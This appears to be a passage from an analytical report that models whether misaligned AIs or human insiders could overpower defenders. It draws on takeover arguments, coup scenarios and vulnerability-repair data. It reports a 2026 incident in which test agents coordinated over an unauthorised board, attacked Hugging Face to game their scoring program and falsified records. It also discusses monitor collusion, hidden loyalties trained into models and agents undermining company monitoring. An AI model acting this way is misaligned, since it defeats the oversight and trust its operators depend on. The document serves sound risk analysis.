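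### Repairs take longer than discoveries

For software, AI has made repair the slowest part of defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. But by late May, open-source maintainers, some of them volunteers, had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. Repairs took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

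Anthropic pointed out that many of those reports were recent and that it probably didn't know about some repairs. But by November the gap between findings and recorded fixes had widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the record gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

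VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has been sceptical of Glasswing from the start. Its comparison makes maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not yet reported many of the findings to them. The record is also probably incomplete, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the record. Still, the backlog is clearly large, and checking reports is a big part of the work. In a newer scheme, Anthropic sends AI findings to maintainers without first checking them by hand. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

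Companies that repair their own code are faster. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities. But even at large organisations, repairs can fall far behind discoveries. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives October figures of over 135,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing and Anthropic's own scanning, and over 9,300 patches, about 7% as many. This is only a rough indication of the backlog, because one patch can fix several flaws and some flaws matter little.

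AI can also write repairs. OpenAI's Defense Factory uses agents to trace a flaw through the code and propose a fix, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), engineers still review and test each patch before adding it to the software. A volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't hire more reviewers the way a company with many engineers can.

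The backlog gives attackers time to find the same flaws. Anthropic has seen AI models rediscover vulnerabilities found by other models more often as they improve, so it will shorten its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027, it will normally publish a serious flaw 30 days after reporting it, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Thirty days is enough time for the average repair, which takes two weeks, but not always enough for users to install it. Anthropic expects some repairs to critical infrastructure to take longer and will negotiate the timing with the makers of the affected systems. If a maintainer misses the deadline, users and attackers can both read about the flaw before it is repaired.

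So far the delay seems to have done little harm. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of its 442 vulnerabilities. That figure leaves out attacks nobody noticed, and the flaws are recent, but it suggests attackers were not using most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic found. Some fixes also arrive in time to stop real attacks. Poland's national computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in widely used network equipment, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed.

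### Whether a visible threat would mobilise states

These examples come from a world where most attacks are small and most defenders have other work to do. Someone who expects misusers to lose could reply that states would behave very differently if everyone's survival were at stake. Governments would pass emergency laws, companies would hand over their best models, and engineers would stop adding features and repair security flaws full-time. In the formula, w might be 0.01 in ordinary times and close to 1 in an emergency, which would cut a misuser's chance from about 9% to 0.1%.

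There is some evidence for this. By October, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing past agent runs, and had raised the share of its computing power used to improve alignment to a "low double-digit percentage". That is a large share for a company whose survival was not at stake, although it wasn't responding to an attack in progress. Within weeks of the World Health Organization calling Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020, governments had told a large part of the world's population to stay at home, but the virus had already reached more than a hundred countries.

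A large mobilisation is little help against a fast attack. If a misuser could disable a country's communications and arrest its leaders in a day, only defences already running and authorised could respond. Such defences could still be enough. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank needed no new law or national emergency to do this. Governments can also prepare by deciding in advance who may disconnect a power station or isolate a data centre, so that some of the capacity they would otherwise have to mobilise is ready from the start.

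Hidden attacks are harder to prepare for. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd imagines many people controlling self-improving AGIs. He argues that the first to attack would probably win by hiding while their AI rapidly became more intelligent and better at attack. If a misuser's 1 unit of capacity doubled every week in secret while everyone else's stayed at 999, the misuser would have 128 units after seven weeks. The formula then gives the misuser a 56% chance if defenders mobilise a tenth of their AI, and 11% if they mobilise all of it.

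Herd's argument depends on the misuser's AI improving much faster than anyone else's. If the defenders' AGIs improve at the same rate, hiding doesn't widen the misuser's lead. A misuser who could grow only by adding computers would also have trouble hiding them, since 128 units would be over a tenth of the world's AI capacity. A more intelligent program on the same computers would be much harder to detect. The argument is therefore more worrying if AI can improve greatly without new hardware, and if most defenders are unwilling to let their own AI improve itself so quickly.

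An attacker can also avoid alarming anyone by taking small steps. The post *more thoughts on the human agi war* accepts an earlier argument that an AGI at war with humanity would make many slow, secret moves without setting off any obvious collective alarm. A human misuser could try the same, but would usually need accomplices, who might talk. GTG-1002's attacks caused nothing like a national emergency. A series of such break-ins could give someone access to important systems while each victim treated the break-in it suffered as an ordinary crime.

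Secrecy is much more useful for killing people than for ruling them. A terrorist can release a virus that spreads for weeks before doctors recognise it, and a later response cannot undo the first infections. Someone who wants to govern must eventually tell people to obey, which reveals the attempt to soldiers, officials and foreign states. Their response will be too late only if the misuser already controls what they would need in order to resist.

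## Whether misaligned AIs would act together and leave no aligned defenders

A plot to seize power needs many people, and any of them can report it. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of going to the police. A plot with 10 members then has about an 82% chance of staying secret, and one with 100 members has about a 13% chance. Potential misusers also have incompatible goals. A doomsday cult and a general planning a coup have little reason to pool their AI, and each would have to worry about what the other would do after they won.

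Misaligned AIs might not have these problems. A developer can run many copies of one model, all with the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If one copy would join a plot in some situation, most others in the same situation probably would too, so adding copies brings little risk of betrayal. The view that misalignment is the larger danger depends heavily on this difference between humans and AIs, but shared weights alone don't establish the difference.

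### A population of AIs against humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He adapts figures from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The same amount of computing used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. Each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer.

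That many copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each machine, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

People could try to switch off the AIs' computers. Karnofsky expects the AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. In the meantime, they might recruit human allies to rent computers and property for them, or mislead a company about what its computers were doing. Recruiting humans would bring back some risk of betrayal, although the AIs might need only a few allies.

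Karnofsky also considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, they will keep one another in check. He replies that this doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. In that case, all that matters is how the AIs' numbers and resources compare with those of humans.

But he assumes the coordination, asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people consistently build AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He says little about how they would coordinate, except that they could email one another. His calculation is a good reason to fear a coordinated population of AIs, but it doesn't show that AIs would coordinate. Hundreds of millions of workers need some way to agree on a plan and change it when something goes wrong, and human-level AIs might find that about as hard as people do.

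In a later post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky says he has argued elsewhere that AIs would likely aim to defeat humanity unless people took specific countermeasures. But he rejects the view that humanity is doomed if very powerful AI arrives soon.

### What the contrast with human misusers requires

Karnofsky's premise combines claims that could be true or false separately:

- **Correlated failure:** many AI systems become misaligned together.
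- **Cooperation:** the misaligned systems act together against people.
- **No aligned defenders:** people have no aligned AI of similar strength left.

The contest formula shows what each claim contributes. As in the baseline, the world has 1,000 units of AI capacity, defenders mobilise a tenth of their capacity, and attack is no easier than defence.

| Situation | Units attacking | Aligned units | Chance that the attackers win |
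|---|---|---|---|
| One system becomes misaligned | 1 | 999 | 1% |
| A tenth of all AI becomes misaligned and acts together | 100 | 900 | 53% |
| Nine tenths becomes misaligned and acts together | 900 | 100 | 99% |
| Nine tenths becomes misaligned, but only one unit attacks | 1 | 100 | 9% |

A misaligned AI faces the same defenders as a terrorist with the same resources if AI failures are not correlated. If misaligned AIs do not cooperate, most of them play no part in the attack, and its chance of success falls from 99% to 9%. People can still respond by mobilising more aligned AI, provided that some of similar strength remains. Full mobilisation cuts the attackers' chance from 53% to 10% when 900 aligned units face 100 misaligned ones, but only from 99% to 90% when 100 aligned units face 900.

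A hundred human misusers who pooled 100 units would have the same 53% chance as the AIs. Misaligned AI is therefore harder to defeat than human misusers only if it is more likely to form a large united force and to leave people with little AI of their own. If any of the three claims is false, misaligned AI looks much more like the human misusers who, according to the argument, are likely to lose.

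### Relative power and shared flaws

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. His example is North Korea, which he estimates has more than 50 nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

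Barak accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity. For a world where many people have superintelligent AI, he divides computing power among attackers, defenders and neutral work for profit. He expects people to stay safe as long as defenders use much more of it than attackers. In the table, only 90 of the 900 aligned units go to defence because the rest are busy with other work. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and protective measures at all times, which would keep the share used for defence from falling too low.

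An obvious weakness of the comparison with North Korea is that misalignment could arise among the defending AIs, whereas North Korea's government has no control over the American army. On the forum LessWrong, where Barak also posted *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a commenter objected that AGIs would be far more alike than people are. The commenter argued that the most powerful AGI could copy itself until it occupied most of the available computing power, and that if alignment failed, different AGIs would become misaligned for the same reason. Another commenter largely agreed, but thought developers could still make AIs' values differ by training them on artificial examples written for that purpose.

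AI developers may not fail independently if they use similar training methods and data. Suppose five developers each run a fifth of the world's AI, and each has a 20% chance of producing misaligned models. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three developers fail, leaving most of the world's AI misaligned, is about 6%. If one shared flaw causes every failure, that chance is 20%.

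A shared cause of failure also makes it more likely that no developer fails. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all five succeed is about 33% when failures are independent and 80% when they share a cause. With a shared cause, there is also a 20% chance that all five fail.

Competition could also affect how much of the best AI is aligned. One LessWrong commenter argued that misaligned AGI is easier to build, so companies that took the time to align theirs would fall behind, and the most powerful AIs at any time would be misaligned. Barak replied that AI has to be aligned to be useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to spend more on alignment. Others pointed out that an AI only pretending to be aligned would seem just as useful until it was too late. Barak's reply is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong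 files, but customers can't reject a product for faults they don't notice.

### Rivalry among misaligned AIs

Even if most AIs became misaligned, they might not want the same thing. Copies of one model share a goal if each wants the world to be a certain way. But if each copy wants a high score on its own task, or wants to keep itself running, the copies may compete. AIs from different companies could have even less in common. An AI invited to join a plot might do better by reporting it to humans, particularly if it trusted them to reward it.

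Rivalry among misaligned AIs protects people much less when they have little aligned AI. Suppose the 900 misaligned units form nine rival groups of 100, and one group attacks while the others stay out. The attacker faces only 100 aligned units, a tenth of them mobilised, and has about a 91% chance of winning. If the other eight groups side with the humans and mobilise to the same extent, its chance falls to 53%. Even if the attacker loses, people would then depend on eight groups of AIs that don't share their aims.

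AIs with different aims could also agree to divide what they won. Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because the strongest party might break it once the humans had lost. Coup plotters face the same problem, and AIs wouldn't necessarily be able to solve it. But copies of an AI that want the same outcome wouldn't need to bargain over it.

### What the agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far about whether AIs will cooperate without anyone's permission. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved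 were copies of one internal research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scoring program pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The investigators had AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 21 as mentioning helping other agents or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

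Once the agents were in contact, they cooperated readily. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined in. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. They often recognised that the attack was outside what they were supposed to do, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another objected to a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

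They were less impressive at coordinating. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Such mistakes didn't prevent the attack, but they would be much more likely to ruin an attempt to overthrow a government.

None of the agents tried to alert a human either, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. If 1,200 people had known about such an attack, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in 100,000. But some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it, so their silence doesn't necessarily show loyalty to a conspiracy.

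The agents seldom reasoned about how to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, and the investigators found no plan to take power from humans. The investigators were not asked to determine whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their willingness to help.

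The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies of a model can misbehave together and help one another, but weak evidence that they would unite against humanity. All or nearly all of the agents came from one developer, so the incident shows little about whether different companies' AIs would cooperate. Hugging Face also defended itself with help from another company's model, so people still had AI that obeyed them.

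Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or looking up answers. Compared with that, she writes, the July incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control over how it develops AI. By that time, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

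A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found it useful to communicate and hide information. This fits the motives the investigators found, but it is only partly reassuring because the agents could use the same skills for a larger aim. However, Cotra's scenario also requires agents to keep a common aim for months and pass it on to newer models. Agents whose only aim is to pass a test have little reason to do that after the test is over.

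### Whether imperfect AI can still defend people

Barak's idea of "bounded misalignment", from *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, is a reason to think people would keep some useful defenders even if every model had faults. He describes current models as sometimes dishonest, disobedient or inclined to cheat, so they already share some faults. But he thinks these failures stay close to the task, so he doesn't expect a model and its monitor both to abandon their tasks for a secret shared goal.

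If this is right, adding more monitors makes people safer. Suppose each monitor misses 30% of violations. If their errors are independent, four monitors together miss less than 1%. If they all miss the same 5% of violations, adding monitors can't bring the miss rate below 5%. And if the monitors collude with the model they are watching, adding more doesn't help. Barak adds that under bounded misalignment a monitor can be at least as capable as the model it watches, so defenders don't have to rely on weaker AI.

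The Hugging Face attack supports part of this view, because the agents' misbehaviour was closely related to their test. But it also shows that giving agents different tasks doesn't prevent them from working on a common deception. The attack doesn't show how a monitor would have behaved, because none of the agents had the job of watching the others. An agent that ignored the attack because reporting wasn't its task might have reported it if assigned to do so, or it might have helped the others, as many agents did.

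Barak says he hasn't precisely defined bounded misalignment or justified his claim that it is the main kind in current models. He also says it may not last as models improve, but he expects careful monitoring during training and after release to reveal any change. Some people think current models already scheme too well for anyone to notice. Barak considers this a reason to use several kinds of monitoring and to begin early in training, before a model could become good at hiding its aims.

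The investigation itself shows how hard it can be to know which AI to trust. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not have read them all in their six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they couldn't rule that out. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, although the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

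People might therefore have plenty of aligned AI but be unable to use it because they can't tell it from misaligned AI. In the formula, this would lower the mobilised share w even if D stayed the same. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* thought people might well win a war against a rogue AI more capable than humans, but that their chances would depend heavily on which AIs they could effectively use. Models from other developers, or older models with a long record of good behaviour, would be valuable even if they were somewhat weaker.

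### When one success is enough

Human misusers who never cooperate can still cause a catastrophe if only one of them needs to succeed. When n independent attempts each have a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 misusers each make an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, higher than the 53% chance they would have if they pooled their AI. Keeping misusers apart therefore doesn't necessarily make a success less likely. It does make lasting rule harder for whoever succeeds, but misusers who aim to kill people don't need lasting rule.

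The result depends on how the attempts are related. If defenders learn from each failure, and each attempt is therefore 5% less likely to succeed than the one before, the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds falls from 63% to about 18%. If all hundred groups use the same AI-generated weapon design, and there is a 1% chance that the design works, the chance of any success is only 1%, but many of the groups may succeed if it does work.

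Barak argues that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller attacks. If a hundred attempts at an enormous attack each had a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be only about 1%. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* doubted that the history of terrorism supports Barak's claim, because terrorists may have had little interest in killing as many people as possible.

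The same commenters disagreed about how much outnumbering the attackers helps defend against biological attack. Barak thought that 5,000 experts trying to foresee and prevent attacks would have a good chance against 50 experts trying to do as much damage as possible. His critic replied that for some engineered organisms, the attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, the two groups would be evenly matched in the contest formula, even if all 5,000 defenders were at work.

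Another commenter pointed out that people would need to survive every dangerous technology that AI made possible, perhaps within a few years. If there were five such technologies and people had a 90% chance of surviving each, their chance of surviving all five would be about 59%. These dangers would exist whether a misaligned AI or a human used the technology. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger comes from the power superintelligence would give people and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than from an AI escaping control.

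## When the misuser is a company leader or a government

The head of a leading AI company has no need to rent, download or steal a frontier model, and the head of a powerful government may be able to order a company to hand one over. Either could start with a large share of the world's best AI, so the reasons to expect a terrorist to lose may not apply to them. Suppose such an insider directs 500 of the world's 1,000 units of AI capacity, and defenders mobilise a tenth of the rest. The contest formula gives the insider about a 91% chance of winning, compared with 1% for a misuser with a single unit. Defenders could mobilise more of their AI, but this helps less as the insider's share grows:

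| Units the insider directs | Defenders mobilise a tenth | Defenders mobilise half | Defenders mobilise everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 250 | 77% | 40% | 25% |
| 500 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 900 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Probably nobody could direct 500 units at a coup today. Even at the largest AI companies, customers use much of the computing power, and a chief executive who suddenly took it all for a private project would attract attention. But an insider also weakens the defence in ways the first column doesn't show. Soldiers and police normally stop a coup, and a head of government may command both. Thousands of copies of a model loyal to one person could also work as a single force, much as misaligned AIs might, without needing to recruit human accomplices.

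### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to individual leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to AI capabilities that matter for a coup.

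Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, and a ruler who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order. If AI does their jobs, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation. Somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys, and a head of government could insist that it follow even his illegal orders. Each replacement might look like ordinary cost-cutting, so opponents might struggle to say when the danger began.

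An AI workforce also makes a plot easier to hide. If each human plotter has a 2% chance of betraying the plot, replacing 90 of 100 plotters with AI raises the chance that it stays secret from about 13% to about 82%.

A developer can train a hidden loyalty into a model without telling the people who will use it. Someone with enough control over training could make a model behave normally in tests and everyday work, but serve one person when it mattered. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the model might pass the loyalty on. Governments and armies would install the new models, giving the plotter influence over systems that officially belonged to others. The plotter might not need many of these systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

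Suppose a chief executive openly directs 200 units, and everyone else has 800. If the defenders mobilise everything, they would expect the chief executive to have a 20% chance of winning. But if 300 of their 800 units are secretly loyal to the chief executive, each side really has 500, and the chance is 50%. If governments hurriedly put all their AI to work in an emergency, they could even give the disloyal systems more authority.

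A company's leaders could have exclusive access to the best model without building anything secret into it. If the company's AI becomes good enough to do AI research, it might help build a better model, which could do the research faster. The leaders could use the newest model for months before anyone outside the company saw it. During that time, they could have far better help than their opponents with hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

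AI companies already limit access to some models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks and some business customers can use it. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such restrictions keep powerful tools away from terrorists, but not from the companies' own leaders. A company that kept 81 flaws like these to itself could attack computers all over the world before anyone else knew about them.

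A president plotting to seize power may not need a better model than anyone else has if the army already runs on obedient AI. A chief executive has no army, so the most practical way to gain control of one may be to put hidden loyalties in the AI it uses.

### Amodei's fear of rulers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguishes misuse for destruction, such as a terrorist attack, from misuse for seizing power. He thinks the second is probably substantially more worrying. He imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works far faster than people. He thinks that if one country's armed forces controlled it and other countries had nothing equivalent, those countries would be as helpless as mice in a war against humans.

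Amodei expects rulers to use AI in four main ways. Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read billions of conversations and identify opponents before they organised. Propaganda could come from a personal AI agent that had known its user for years. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy, including how to combine the other three. He accepts that democracies have legitimate uses for some of these tools, particularly drones. His main fear about drones is that a handful of people could run an army without anyone else's cooperation.

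Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Next he ranks democracies with competitive AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that AI companies are awkward for him to discuss, and he has an obvious interest in where they rank. He puts them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. But they could use their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate for companies like his. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals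 use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

Much of Amodei's reasoning agrees with the parity premise. He argues that friendly drones could stop hostile ones, or AI security could stop AI hackers, only if the defenders' AI is comparably powerful. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker with a large lead, because the attacker's AI might find a country's submarines or disable its warning satellites. During a takeover by surveillance and propaganda, there might also never be a moment when a nuclear response seemed justified.

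But he also describes a world in which parity exists and fails to protect people. Several autocracies might each have powerful AI and be unable to conquer one another, while each represses its own population, which has no powerful AI. Another government's AI may deter an invasion, but that government won't necessarily risk a war to free someone else's citizens. In the contest formula, D should therefore include only AI that somebody would use on the victims' behalf.

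Amodei's proposed remedy creates a similar problem. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to gain a dominant position in AI, partly by refusing to sell chips to China. The larger their lead, the less any outsider could do if one of their governments used AI to end democracy at home. Amodei recognises this danger, comparing well-armed democracies to an immune system that can attack the body. He would ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but the ban would help only if someone could enforce it against the government that controls the AI.

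### How close the leading developers are

Anyone who tried to seize power with AI today would face rivals with very similar models. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, gave Anthropic's best model 58 in late October, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. A few weeks later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put the three companies within two points. Meta's best model was nine points behind Google's. PYMNTS then reported 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, six points above Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after Fable 5.2.

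Votes by users also show small differences. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly review of AI, found four companies within 25 points of one another in March. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the ranking for 16–22 November, Google's best model had 1,527 points, Meta's 1,511 and Anthropic's 1,506. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Google's 21-point lead over Anthropic means that users would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. IT之家 cautions that the votes measure what users like, not absolute ability, and users may like a model's answers even if it would be little help in a coup.

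Leads have also become much shorter. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its Capabilities Index for about a year after the model's release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

Rival states are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A criminal with a downloaded model has a similar lag, but Chinese companies can also train new models, and the Chinese state can build data centres. If an American company or government tried to take over the world, China would probably be a serious opponent even with somewhat weaker models.

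Ordinary people may have less capable models to fall back on. The best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's October index scored 46, 12 points below the leader, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap was three points on the previous version of the index. The new version uses different tests, most with private questions or answers, which may explain part of the increase.

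The rankings are seriously limited because they mostly cover models that companies have chosen to release or announce. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the two largest American developers, rates Anthropic and OpenAI as level but mentions that people inside both companies fear what their unreleased models can do. A chief executive planning a coup would have a strong reason to keep the best model secret. The company's public score would stay the same, and its rivals might not know that they had fallen behind.

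Computing power matters as well as model quality. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Neither company has an overwhelming advantage by that measure, but the figures don't show how many working computers each has now.

Amodei also worries that a lead could grow because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Suppose two companies have all the world's AI between them, and one is always seven weeks behind the other. If each company's capacity doubles every six months, the leader has about 1.2 times as much as its rival. If AI starts to do the research and capacity doubles every week, the leader has 128 times as much, and its chance of defeating a fully mobilised rival rises from about 55% to about 99%. A seven-week lead is therefore reassuring only while progress remains fairly gradual. The growth rates in this example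 are invented, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments might prevent growth anywhere near this fast.

Competitors can therefore protect well against a developer that is slightly ahead, but very little against one with a runaway lead. Even a close competitor can't search the other company's offices or inspect its computers. Parity between companies can stop a coup only if a government, court or army uses the rival models.

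### Staff, courts and models that refuse

People inside the company could stop a coup without any AI of their own. An engineer who noticed a suspicious change in a model's training might tell a journalist or refuse to install it. This protection doesn't depend on other companies' AI, so it could work even if the company's models were far better than theirs. But if the company gained its lead by having AI do its research, then by the time it was most dangerous it might employ few engineers who understood the work well enough to notice such a change.

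Courts could order a company to open its records, and police could cut off its electricity, however intelligent its models were. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to ProPakistani. The suspension is good evidence that a government can quickly take a leading model away from its customers, but weaker evidence that officials could stop a company's own staff from using a model in secret. Legal power also becomes less useful if the company has already compromised the police's computers, which a large enough lead in AI might allow.

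The same power could help a president seize control. He could order companies to cut off opposition parties, newspapers or rebellious state governments while his own officials kept their access. A court might rule against him, but it would need officials to carry out its ruling. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch. He adds that the laws restricting governments don't account for what AI can do, such as carrying out mass surveillance or automating large numbers of important decisions.

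The AI itself could also be an obstacle, because developers could train models to refuse any request to help with a coup. Barak mentions that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, has a section on this. If the most capable model reliably refused, its lead over other models wouldn't help the plotters. Refusal would become more valuable as that lead grew, because nobody could replace the model with an equally good one. But a person in charge of training may be able to remove the refusals. Refusals protect people only if other staff guard the training process, or at least check whether the army has received the same version as everyone else.

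Barak thinks a defence that relies on the character of models will certainly fail. One reason is that he doesn't want AI to have the freedom such a role would require. He thinks Edward Snowden helped Americans' civil liberties by revealing secret surveillance programmes, but he wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself to leak classified documents. Models also tend to lack context. A human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news, whereas a model on a classified network may know only what its users tell it. Finally, armies need weapons and planning systems that follow predictable rules, so they will press developers for models that refuse less.

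His first objection is stronger against an AI that acts on its own than against one that declines to help. A model could refuse to plan the arrest of a parliament without leaking anything or taking any decision away from elected leaders. His point about context is harder to answer, because a plotter can divide a coup into small tasks that look innocent, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with their attacks. A model has little reason to refuse a request to draw up a guard rota or map a broadcaster's network.

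### AI for the people who oversee

Barak would rather give strong AI to the bodies that oversee governments and companies. He thinks the qualities that make a model a poor hero could make it a good monitor. It can follow fixed rules, and officials can't hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. Its operators can also erase its memory after an inspection, so a government could let it read secrets it wouldn't show a human inspector. A parliamentary committee with such a monitor could check every order a ministry gave its AI in a year. It would be much more likely to notice a purge of political opponents this way than by questioning a minister for an afternoon.

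If one developer is far ahead, the overseers have to choose which model to trust. That developer's model would be capable enough to understand what it was checking, but it might have a hidden loyalty to the person under investigation. Barak's reasons for expecting a model and its monitor not to collude don't apply if the developer deliberately trains the same loyalty into both. A rival's model would be less likely to share the loyalty, but it might be too weak to recognise a subtle plot.

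A monitor less capable than the misuser's AI could still check how much computing power a chief executive is using, who has given instructions to the army's AI, or whether someone changed a model after its last safety test. The monitor needs complete and honest records, and its operators need a legal right to see them. This oversight can still work when the misuser's AI is fairly far ahead of the monitor, if it begins before that gap appears. It would be much harder to establish afterwards, because the people under scrutiny might by then have more power than the legislature.

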